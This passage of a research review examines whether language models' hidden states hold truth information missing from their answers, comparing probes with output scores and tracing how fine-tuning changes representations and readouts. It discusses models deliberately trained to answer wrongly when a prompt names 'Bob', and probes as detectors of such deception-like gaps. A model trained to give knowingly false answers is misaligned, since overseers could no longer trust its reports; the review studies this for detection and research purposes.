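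The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of question. Its average lead over the best output score was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B, and 40% across the three models. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the lead was 12.5%.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows the scores from Gemma-2-9B.

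| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, but it gives both a probability below 0.5, so with the usual threshold it would reject every answer in the table. Probes can have offsets too, and they don't affect K.

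For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. A threshold offset can't explain these cases. They are good evidence that a model's hidden states can help identify a correct answer that the model would almost never write.

The practical benefit was much smaller than the 40% figure might suggest. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe rated highest raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time. So the probe often missed the right answer because the model hadn't produced it in any of the samples.

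Orgad, Toker and colleagues had earlier found, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), that probes on the answer's tokens predicted errors better than logits or P(True). They also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error. But probes tested on a dataset they weren't trained on rarely beat the logits alone. Part of a probe's advantage may therefore come from learning what errors look like in one dataset.

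Gekhman and colleagues' result has a similar weakness, because they trained their probe on labelled answers but did not train the output scores. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every possible score based on the output, but they tested only three. P(True) was the best of these in every setting, and a better prompt for it, or a trained combination of all three, might have narrowed the gap.

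### The choice of output score

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also report large gaps, but the output score they used is weak. They took the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers along that direction. In five models with one to eight billion parameters, the direction beat output probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on two factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The direction's AUC for judging individual answers as right or wrong was a modest 0.693, compared with 0.578 for output probabilities.

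The output score was cloze scoring, which measures how probable the text of each option is as a continuation of the question. This method penalises right answers with unusual wording, and the model cannot compare the options.

Other output scores avoid these problems. Researchers can show the model all the options labeled with letters and compare the letters' probabilities, or they can use P(True), which did better than the probability of writing the answer in all of Gekhman and colleagues' tests. So if a probe on the hidden states beats cloze scoring, that doesn't show that the hidden states hold more than the model's outputs.

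The direction's lead over cloze scoring may be largest on TruthfulQA because the wrong answers there are common misconceptions, to which a model trained on web text would tend to assign high probability. Cloze scoring was 29% to 40% accurate on TruthfulQA, while the direction reached 72% to 81%. But the researchers had fitted the direction to fifty other TruthfulQA questions, so it could reflect something that right answers in that dataset have in common, such as denying a popular belief. In two of the three models they compared, the TruthfulQA direction was almost at right angles to the directions from the factual benchmarks. A direction from ordinary factual questions also failed to transfer to TruthfulQA.

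### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

Liu, Casper and colleagues were already questioning what such gaps mean in 2023. Their paper *Cognitive Dissonance* compared probes with output probabilities in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On GPT-J, the probe outperformed the output probabilities by 0.7 percentage points on yes/no questions from BoolQ, 4.5 on science questions from SciQ, and 20.6 on true and false claims from CREAK.

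Liu and colleagues looked for cases where the probe was confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, since these would most resemble deception. Such cases were common only on CREAK. On the other datasets, one of the two was usually uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibrated probabilities. GPT-J's own accuracy on CREAK was 50.4%, which is what a large threshold offset would produce. Liu and colleagues didn't correct for an offset, and they suspected that a better prompt would change the CREAK results substantially.

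Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's own beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the outputs contained information the probe had missed. Training on labels also explained part of the probe's lead. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but were 1.7 points worse on BoolQ.

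Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states help detect wrong answers beyond the other information available to an observer. They trained a baseline on the prompt, the answer text, the token probabilities, and how consistently the model answered when asked repeatedly, then measured how much adding the hidden states improved AUC.

One task was to give the catalogue number of a hacking technique or software weakness from its description. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent number. The other task was a multiple-choice cybersecurity test.

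| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On catalogue numbers, a probe with an AUC above 0.9 added almost nothing, because the number itself was enough to predict most of Qwen's errors (AUC 0.983). On multiple choice, the probe was less accurate but more useful, and hidden states alone slightly outperformed the full output baseline, even though that baseline included information from repeated sampling.

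Hidden states look more valuable when the baseline leaves out information. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues added the explanations to the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing token probabilities and sampling information from the baseline increased the gain on both tasks, but only because the baseline got worse.

Carmichael (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 14 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. Controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal. How much remained depended on the models' architecture and training, so a large gap in one model is weak evidence of a similar gap in another.

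Simple features of the text sometimes predict correctness better than hidden states do. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For the 4B model, ten text features such as length and completeness achieved AUCs of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for hidden states. Many of the wrong conclusions were fragments, which could be spotted from the text alone.

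### Detecting hard questions

A probe can also predict errors without being able to tell which answer to a given question is right. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so it can do this by detecting difficulty.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states. The probes used only the question. On complete test sets, another model's states generally worked about as well as the model's own. This suggests that much of the signal concerns the question rather than any private knowledge of the model, but the result could also arise because models tend to get the same questions right. In the factual tests, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time.

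Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's on factual questions, but none in mathematics. A model's hidden states may hold information about whether it has retrieved a particular fact that another model's states can't fully replace.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used question category as a measure of difficulty, since accuracy ranged from 62.2% in one category to 19.5% in another. When the baseline included category, adding hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall, which was within the noise. Among questions on obscure subjects, adding them made the prediction 2.5 points worse.

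But question difficulty can't explain why a probe succeeds when it compares two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares answers both within and across questions, using models that run the same layers repeatedly. When the probe compared answers to different questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to a single question. This supports Gekhman and colleagues' decision to measure knowledge one question at a time.

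Hidden states may also not reveal some errors at all. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) separated false answers that followed a strong but misleading association from those with no basis in what the model had learned. The baseless answers had hidden states that could be distinguished fairly reliably from those of true answers, but the states for misleading associations largely overlapped with those of correct answers. They conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true.

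### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. A probe can look strong compared with the model's chosen answers or cloze scores but add very little to a well-chosen margin or a trained combination of outputs.

The tasks also differ. In Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, the prompt contains all the necessary information and the model only has to give a verdict, so the margin is directly tied to the judgement. In open recall, a right answer shares probability with every other name and wording the model could produce, so the probability of writing an answer is a poor measure of whether the model can recognise it. P(True) avoids this problem, which may be why it did better than the other output scores in Gekhman and colleagues' tests.

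The same scores can give different results depending on whether answers are compared within each question or across questions. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question have margins of 5 and 4, and those to another have margins of 2 and 1. The right answer has the higher margin within each question, so K is 1. Across both questions, however, the AUC is only 0.75, because the wrong answer to the first question has a higher margin than the right answer to the second. A probe that removed the difference between the questions could raise the AUC to 1 without improving the choice of answer to either.

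The results make a small gap likely when a model judges a proposed answer, at least in models with several billion parameters. A larger gap is plausible for obscure facts. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the results from Qwen3-32B are too little evidence to show what happens in much larger models.

On ordinary prompts, UnifiedQA's calibrated answers were already almost as accurate as CCS. But when the prompt asked for the incorrect answer, accuracy was 27%, which an offset alone can't explain. UnifiedQA's margins must often have favoured the wrong option, much as Qwen3-4B's did with arbitrary symbols.

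The published comparison gives the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers, but not the AUC of its margins. If that AUC were 0.2, reversing the margins would give 0.8, and the output probabilities would contain much the same information as the probe. The probe's remaining advantage would be that its direction kept the same sign when the prompt changed. This stability would support claim (c), but it wouldn't show that the hidden states held knowledge missing from the model's output.

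## Does fine-tuning change what a model represents or how it answers?

The UnifiedQA experiment measured the model only after fine-tuning. It can't show what fine-tuning contributed, because the base model might have had the same gap between its hidden states and its answers. Finding out requires taking the same measurements before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could change how the model represents the text it is judging, the readout that turns this representation into an answer, or both. If the truth direction comes from the base model, as claim (d) holds, a probe trained on the base model should work on the tuned model without retraining.

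### Base-model probes in tuned models

A truth direction seems to require pretraining. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested four kinds of probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. The AUCs on new statements ranged from 0.50 to 0.58. With the pretrained weights, all four probes reached 1.0. The probes therefore can't create the distinction by themselves, but this experiment doesn't show how later training affects it.

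Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether the direction carries over. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained versions: Meta's Instruct model, which had full post-training, and a model that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. The prompt gave four labelled statements and then a new one to label TRUE or FALSE. They computed a difference-of-means direction from the last token's hidden state on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table shows accuracy in percent.

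| Test dataset | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe averages 93.2% on the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own probe averages 92.7%, so retraining the probe brought no benefit. The results for the SFT version are similar.

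The directions also had nearly the same effect on the models' answers. Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to the Instruct model's hidden states or subtracted it, which moved the answers 66% to 90% of the way to a fully confident opposite answer. The Instruct model's own direction moved them 62% to 88% of the way.

Directions don't always transfer this well. The Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every prompt in a harmless set, while the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%. This makes the result for truth more convincing, because it shows that the method doesn't find transfer for every direction.

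Du and colleagues also copied hidden states for individual facts between base and tuned models. Base-model states almost always worked in the tuned models, but tuned-model states often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding new ones.

These experiments support claim (d) for simple statements. But after four solved examples, the hidden state of the last token may mainly represent the word the model is about to produce. The inherited direction could then represent whether the model is about to answer TRUE, which would match whether the statement is true as long as the model answers correctly.

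*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) applies the same idea to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. It scores the heads of a base model for truthfulness and reuses those scores for models fine-tuned from it, including models that also process images.

A change in a model's hidden states is weak evidence about how it represents truth unless the probe specifically tests for truth. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This training changed the hidden states in a way that a probe could detect from the first layer with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. A probe that compares a tuned model with its base can therefore succeed by detecting that fine-tuning took place.

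### Answers that fine-tuning repaired

Du and colleagues used statements that both models can mostly judge correctly, whereas the suggestion about UnifiedQA concerns cases where a model represents the truth but answers wrongly. In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam looked for such cases in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. For three of the base models, the developers had released checkpoints (saved copies) from each stage of post-training.

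Laubrock scores probes and answers on the same scale, using a measure from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.5) = 0. If the margins for true and false statements are normally distributed with the same spread, d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1, an AUC of 0.92 gives 2, and an AUC of 0.24 gives −1. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so a negative value means the model ranks the items the wrong way round. A perfect AUC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps d′ at a value that depends on the number of items, which is 4.54 for 748 pairs.

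The main truth test used 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Each model received the same plain prompt before and after post-training. The table shows d′ for the answers and for probes on the last prompt token, two thirds of the way through the layers.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
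|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Fine-tuning improved the answers in four of the six models, while the probes stayed at or near the maximum. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning raised the AUC of the answers from about 0.71 to 0.99. The Apertus base model mostly ranked false statements above true ones, and fine-tuning made the ranking almost perfect. OLMo 3's answers got worse, but d′ exaggerates differences near the top of the scale. The fall in d′ from 4.54 to 3.77 corresponds to a drop in AUC from almost 1 to 0.996.

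The results for Gemma are less reliable, because its base models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about 20–25% on these statements. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models also had a large threshold offset, and answered "False" almost every time, much as the untuned Qwen3-0.6B answered YES. But an offset can't explain Apertus's negative d′.

These results are the opposite of what was suggested about UnifiedQA. The gap between the probe and the model's answers was largest before fine-tuning, and training on example responses mostly closed it.

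Fine-tuning made much less difference on affirmative statements covering a wide range of facts. OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of 1.79 before post-training and 1.84 after it, compared with 2.15 for the base model's probe, so the hidden states held little information that the answers didn't already reflect. In OLMo 3, d′ fell for both the answers (from 1.61 to 1.34) and the probe (from 1.89 to 1.64), which looks more like a loss of information than a problem with the readout.

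### Did the base models represent the negation?

The ceiling scores don't prove that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements. Laubrock trained those probes only on negated statements, so they could have classified each statement as if the "not" were absent and then reversed the result. Haller and colleagues' probes could have done the same.

A second probe avoids this problem. Laubrock trained it on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated statements from the same checkpoint. The table shows the resulting d′.

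| Model | Base | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | 3.05 |

Before fine-tuning, the direction that separated true from false simple statements ranked negated statements the wrong way round. After fine-tuning, it ranked them the right way round, with very good separation in Apertus and modest separation in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning therefore changed the models' answers and also their hidden states, at least at the last token.

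The study's title suggests that the base models represented the truth but misread it. They may instead have represented the association between city and country without fully combining it with the negation. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations. Bürger and colleagues found a direction in a different base model, LLaMA3-8B, that separated true from false statements both with and without negation, so some base models can combine the association with the negation.

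### Where the repair happened

A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, so researchers can swap layers or hidden states between them. Model stitching joins the first layers of one checkpoint to the remaining layers of the other. Activation patching runs both checkpoints on the same prompt, then replaces one checkpoint's hidden states for selected tokens at one layer with the other's. Stitching helps show which layers carry a change, while patching helps show which part of the prompt carries it at a given layer.

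Laubrock traced the repair of negated statements to the middle layers by replacing the tuned model's lower layers with the base model's, a method called stitching. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, replacing the lowest 8 left d′ at its maximum of 4.15 on a subset of 300 pairs. Replacing 12 reduced it to 1.33, and replacing 16 reduced it to −0.94. OLMo 2 also kept the repair with 8 base layers and lost it with 16.

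Patching showed that fine-tuning changed more than the readout in OLMo 2. Putting the tuned model's states for the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though the rest of the computation came from the base model. If fine-tuning had changed only the readout, this swap should have had no effect. It still transferred 75% when the question came after the statement, where the statement's states couldn't draw on it. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement even when the model had not yet processed the question.

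In Apertus, fine-tuning came closer to changing only the readout. The statement's states transferred at most 23%, while the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. The statement's states transferred at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The figure for Gemma 3 4B may understate their contribution, because when Laubrock did the reverse and put the base model's statement states into the tuned model, d′ fell from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11.

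In all four models, the states after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. The change may have arisen elsewhere, because those states had already collected information from the statement in earlier layers.

### Answers that post-training made worse

Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Across this prompt and two other wordings, the average decline was 0.29. Individual results depended heavily on the wording, and only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts.

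Probes still separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. But this is weak evidence that the models represented authorship, because a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. The probes may have detected the same differences in vocabulary, which almost any hidden state that preserves the words of the text would contain.

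There was also no single "AI-written" direction. In both Gemma models, probes trained on the newspaper segments had a median d′ of −0.46 on the chats, because features typical of AI text in one set were typical of human text in the other. A d′ below zero for the answers can therefore mean that a model applies the same rule to every kind of text and that the rule is wrong for some kinds.

The best evidence for where the change occurs comes from moving probes between base and post-trained models. On the text tokens, a transferred probe lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. On the last prompt token, it lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many of the probes on text tokens had the maximum score, which can hide small changes, but the losses were also small on the chats, where this wasn't a problem.

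This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues, whose probes transferred almost perfectly on the last token. Layer depth may explain much of the difference. Du and colleagues used one layer, chosen because truth had a strong effect there, whereas Laubrock's largest losses are near the output. The four solved examples in Du and colleagues' prompts may also have led both models to use the last token in the same way.

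At layer 16, the patching results matched the probe results. Swapping the states of the text's tokens between the base and SFT versions of each model, OLMo 2 and Apertus, changed almost nothing. Swapping the states of the tokens after the text transferred the whole difference between the versions on the textbook summaries. In the lower layers, the states of the text's tokens also carried part of the change in Apertus, but none of it in OLMo 2.

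In the stitching experiments, the first eight layers mattered most for Apertus, while the change in OLMo 2 built up over about 14 layers. Fine-tuning evidently did more than adjust the last step before the output. The exact layers are uncertain because some stitched models scored well above or below both of the models they came from. For example, a model with eight layers from the SFT version of Apertus and the rest from the base version had a d′ of −0.50, while the two original models scored −0.04 and 0.43.

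### Training labels set the direction

The fine-tuning data may help explain why post-training helped with negation and hurt with authorship. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a text was AI-written. A sample of Apertus's data showed the same pattern. Such a search can miss unusual phrasings and can't show which examples caused the improvement.

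A training experiment gives better evidence. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in most versions, added 1,994 judgments about whether a German news text was AI-written. One version had correct labels and another had random labels. A third followed the stereotype that AI writing is more formal, so the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts were labelled as AI. The table shows the d′ of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

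| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct labels made the answers excellent on news and good on textbook summaries, but pushed them below chance on the chats. A newly trained probe still separated human from AI chats about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model. Fine-tuning on correct answers can therefore make some other answers worse while the information stays in the hidden states.

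Laubrock could also predict which chats the model would misjudge. A probe trained on news in the base model, before fine-tuning, scored each chat. These scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on short sequences of words or characters predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. Fine-tuning seems to have made the answers follow a feature that the base model already represented, even where that feature was misleading.

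The experiment doesn't explain the decline after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. The version with no added judgments stayed close to the base model, but the official version fell to about −0.5 on both the newspaper segments and the textbook summaries. The official fine-tuning used about 940,000 conversations and updated all of the model's weights, while Laubrock used LoRA.

### Models trained to answer wrongly in one context

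Wrong answers were a side effect in the experiments so far, but Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to give them in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "12 + 34 = 56" true.

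Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then applied them to prompts with Bob. They measured how much of the difference between wrong and right the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

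Contrast pairs have the same problem here as in the UnifiedQA experiment, because the probe is applied to text that already contains a proposed answer. But Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before any answer appeared. Logistic regression on the model's state at that token recovered 68% in the harder test. These models therefore held information about the truth in the same run that produced the wrong answer, which the UnifiedQA experiment couldn't show.

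The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answer. Good results on Alice's prompts can't rule this out, as with Jayabahu's probes on honest cases. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. The original direction failed in the later layers, but the truth was still available there. A new probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts reached an AUC of 0.862 on the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

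In the harder test, CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. One would hope for the reverse, because CCS needs no labels and could therefore train on every available question.

Varying the prompt wording also weakened CCS. In one experiment with Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt template with one chosen at random from ten or more. The share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about −1%, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

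Most of the quirky models used LoRA. In a comparison that left out the largest model, the best method recovered 76% with LoRA and 69% with training of all the weights. This small difference suggests that heavier fine-tuning may disturb the truth direction more.

Training also encouraged the quirky models to keep representing the truth, because they still needed it to answer Alice's prompts. Training a model only on wrong answers doesn't encourage this. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* studied models trained that way but didn't test whether they still represented the right answers.

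### Fine-tuning builds on what is already linear

Laubrock's training experiment suggests that fine-tuning connects answers to features the model already has. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides broader evidence from factual knowledge. Mehri and Schütze took a relation the model had already learned, such as the one from places to continents, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places, using invented contexts such as a novel in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab. The fine-tuning data never stated the rule linking continents to labels. They tested whether a model that learned to match Paris with "crab" would also choose "crab" for Munich.

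They did this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the hidden state of the place name:

linear readability = probe accuracy on unseen subjects − accuracy of always guessing the most common answer

All the models learned their training examples perfectly. How well they labelled new subjects varied between relations, and linear readability predicted much of this variation. The correlation within each model was 0.87 to 0.92, and it was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects occur in pretraining text, and how well the model could state the original facts.

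The ability to state the facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. These fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for linear readability. So a model can answer questions about a relation and still fail to use it to learn something new.

The tuned models' errors also matched the probe's top answers more often than they matched the models' own top answers before tuning. If a tuned model gave Munich the label "zebra", Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether the probe had ranked Asia highly for Munich. They found that 21.5% of the errors were among the probe's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. For the original model's top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most errors remain unexplained.

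The study is correlational, so some other property of a relation could make it both linear and easy to build on. It also deals with facts such as locations and languages rather than judgments of true and false. Still, if a base model already has a linear truth direction, question-answering fine-tuning would probably use it, because that would be an easy way to fit the training answers.

### What carries over to UnifiedQA

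UnifiedQA was trained on correct answers, with no training on preferences or rewards, so its fine-tuning is most like the supervised stage in newer models. The answers to negated statements changed during that stage in OLMo 2 and Apertus, which makes UnifiedQA's lack of later stages less of a problem when comparing it with newer models.

The finding most likely to generalize is that fine-tuning on correct answers improves how a model turns what it represents into answers, for questions like those in the training data. The effects on other questions are uncertain. This fits UnifiedQA's results on ordinary prompts, where the accuracy of its answers rose more than the accuracy of its supervised probes. It also fits the idea that UnifiedQA had learned to answer whatever question comes first, just as the answers of Laubrock's models came to depend on features of news.

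UnifiedQA plausibly inherited its truth direction from T5, since probes trained on base Llama models also work well on their fine-tuned versions. But Burns and colleagues trained separate probes on T5 and UnifiedQA, which doesn't establish that the models share a direction, because two probes can both be accurate while using different directions. Even if the models do share one, it may come from the answer keys in T5's pretraining.

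The results from the quirky models apply less well to UnifiedQA. Those models learned a specific rule for when to answer wrongly, alongside the correct answers to the same kind of question, whereas UnifiedQA learned no such rule and failed because the prompt was unfamiliar. The results show that a truth direction can survive when the answers are wrong, but not that it usually does after ordinary question-answering training. UnifiedQA also predates LoRA, so the somewhat weaker results from training all the weights are more relevant.

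The findings about location don't carry over to UnifiedQA, which is built on T5. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the text's tokens can't draw on a question that comes after them, which is why patching can separate the representation of the text from the processing that follows it. In T5's encoder, a question anywhere in the input can change the state of every word in the passage, and the decoder then does further processing that has no counterpart in a decoder-only model. This makes it harder to separate what UnifiedQA represents from how it answers, and the published probes that find a robust direction examine only the encoder.
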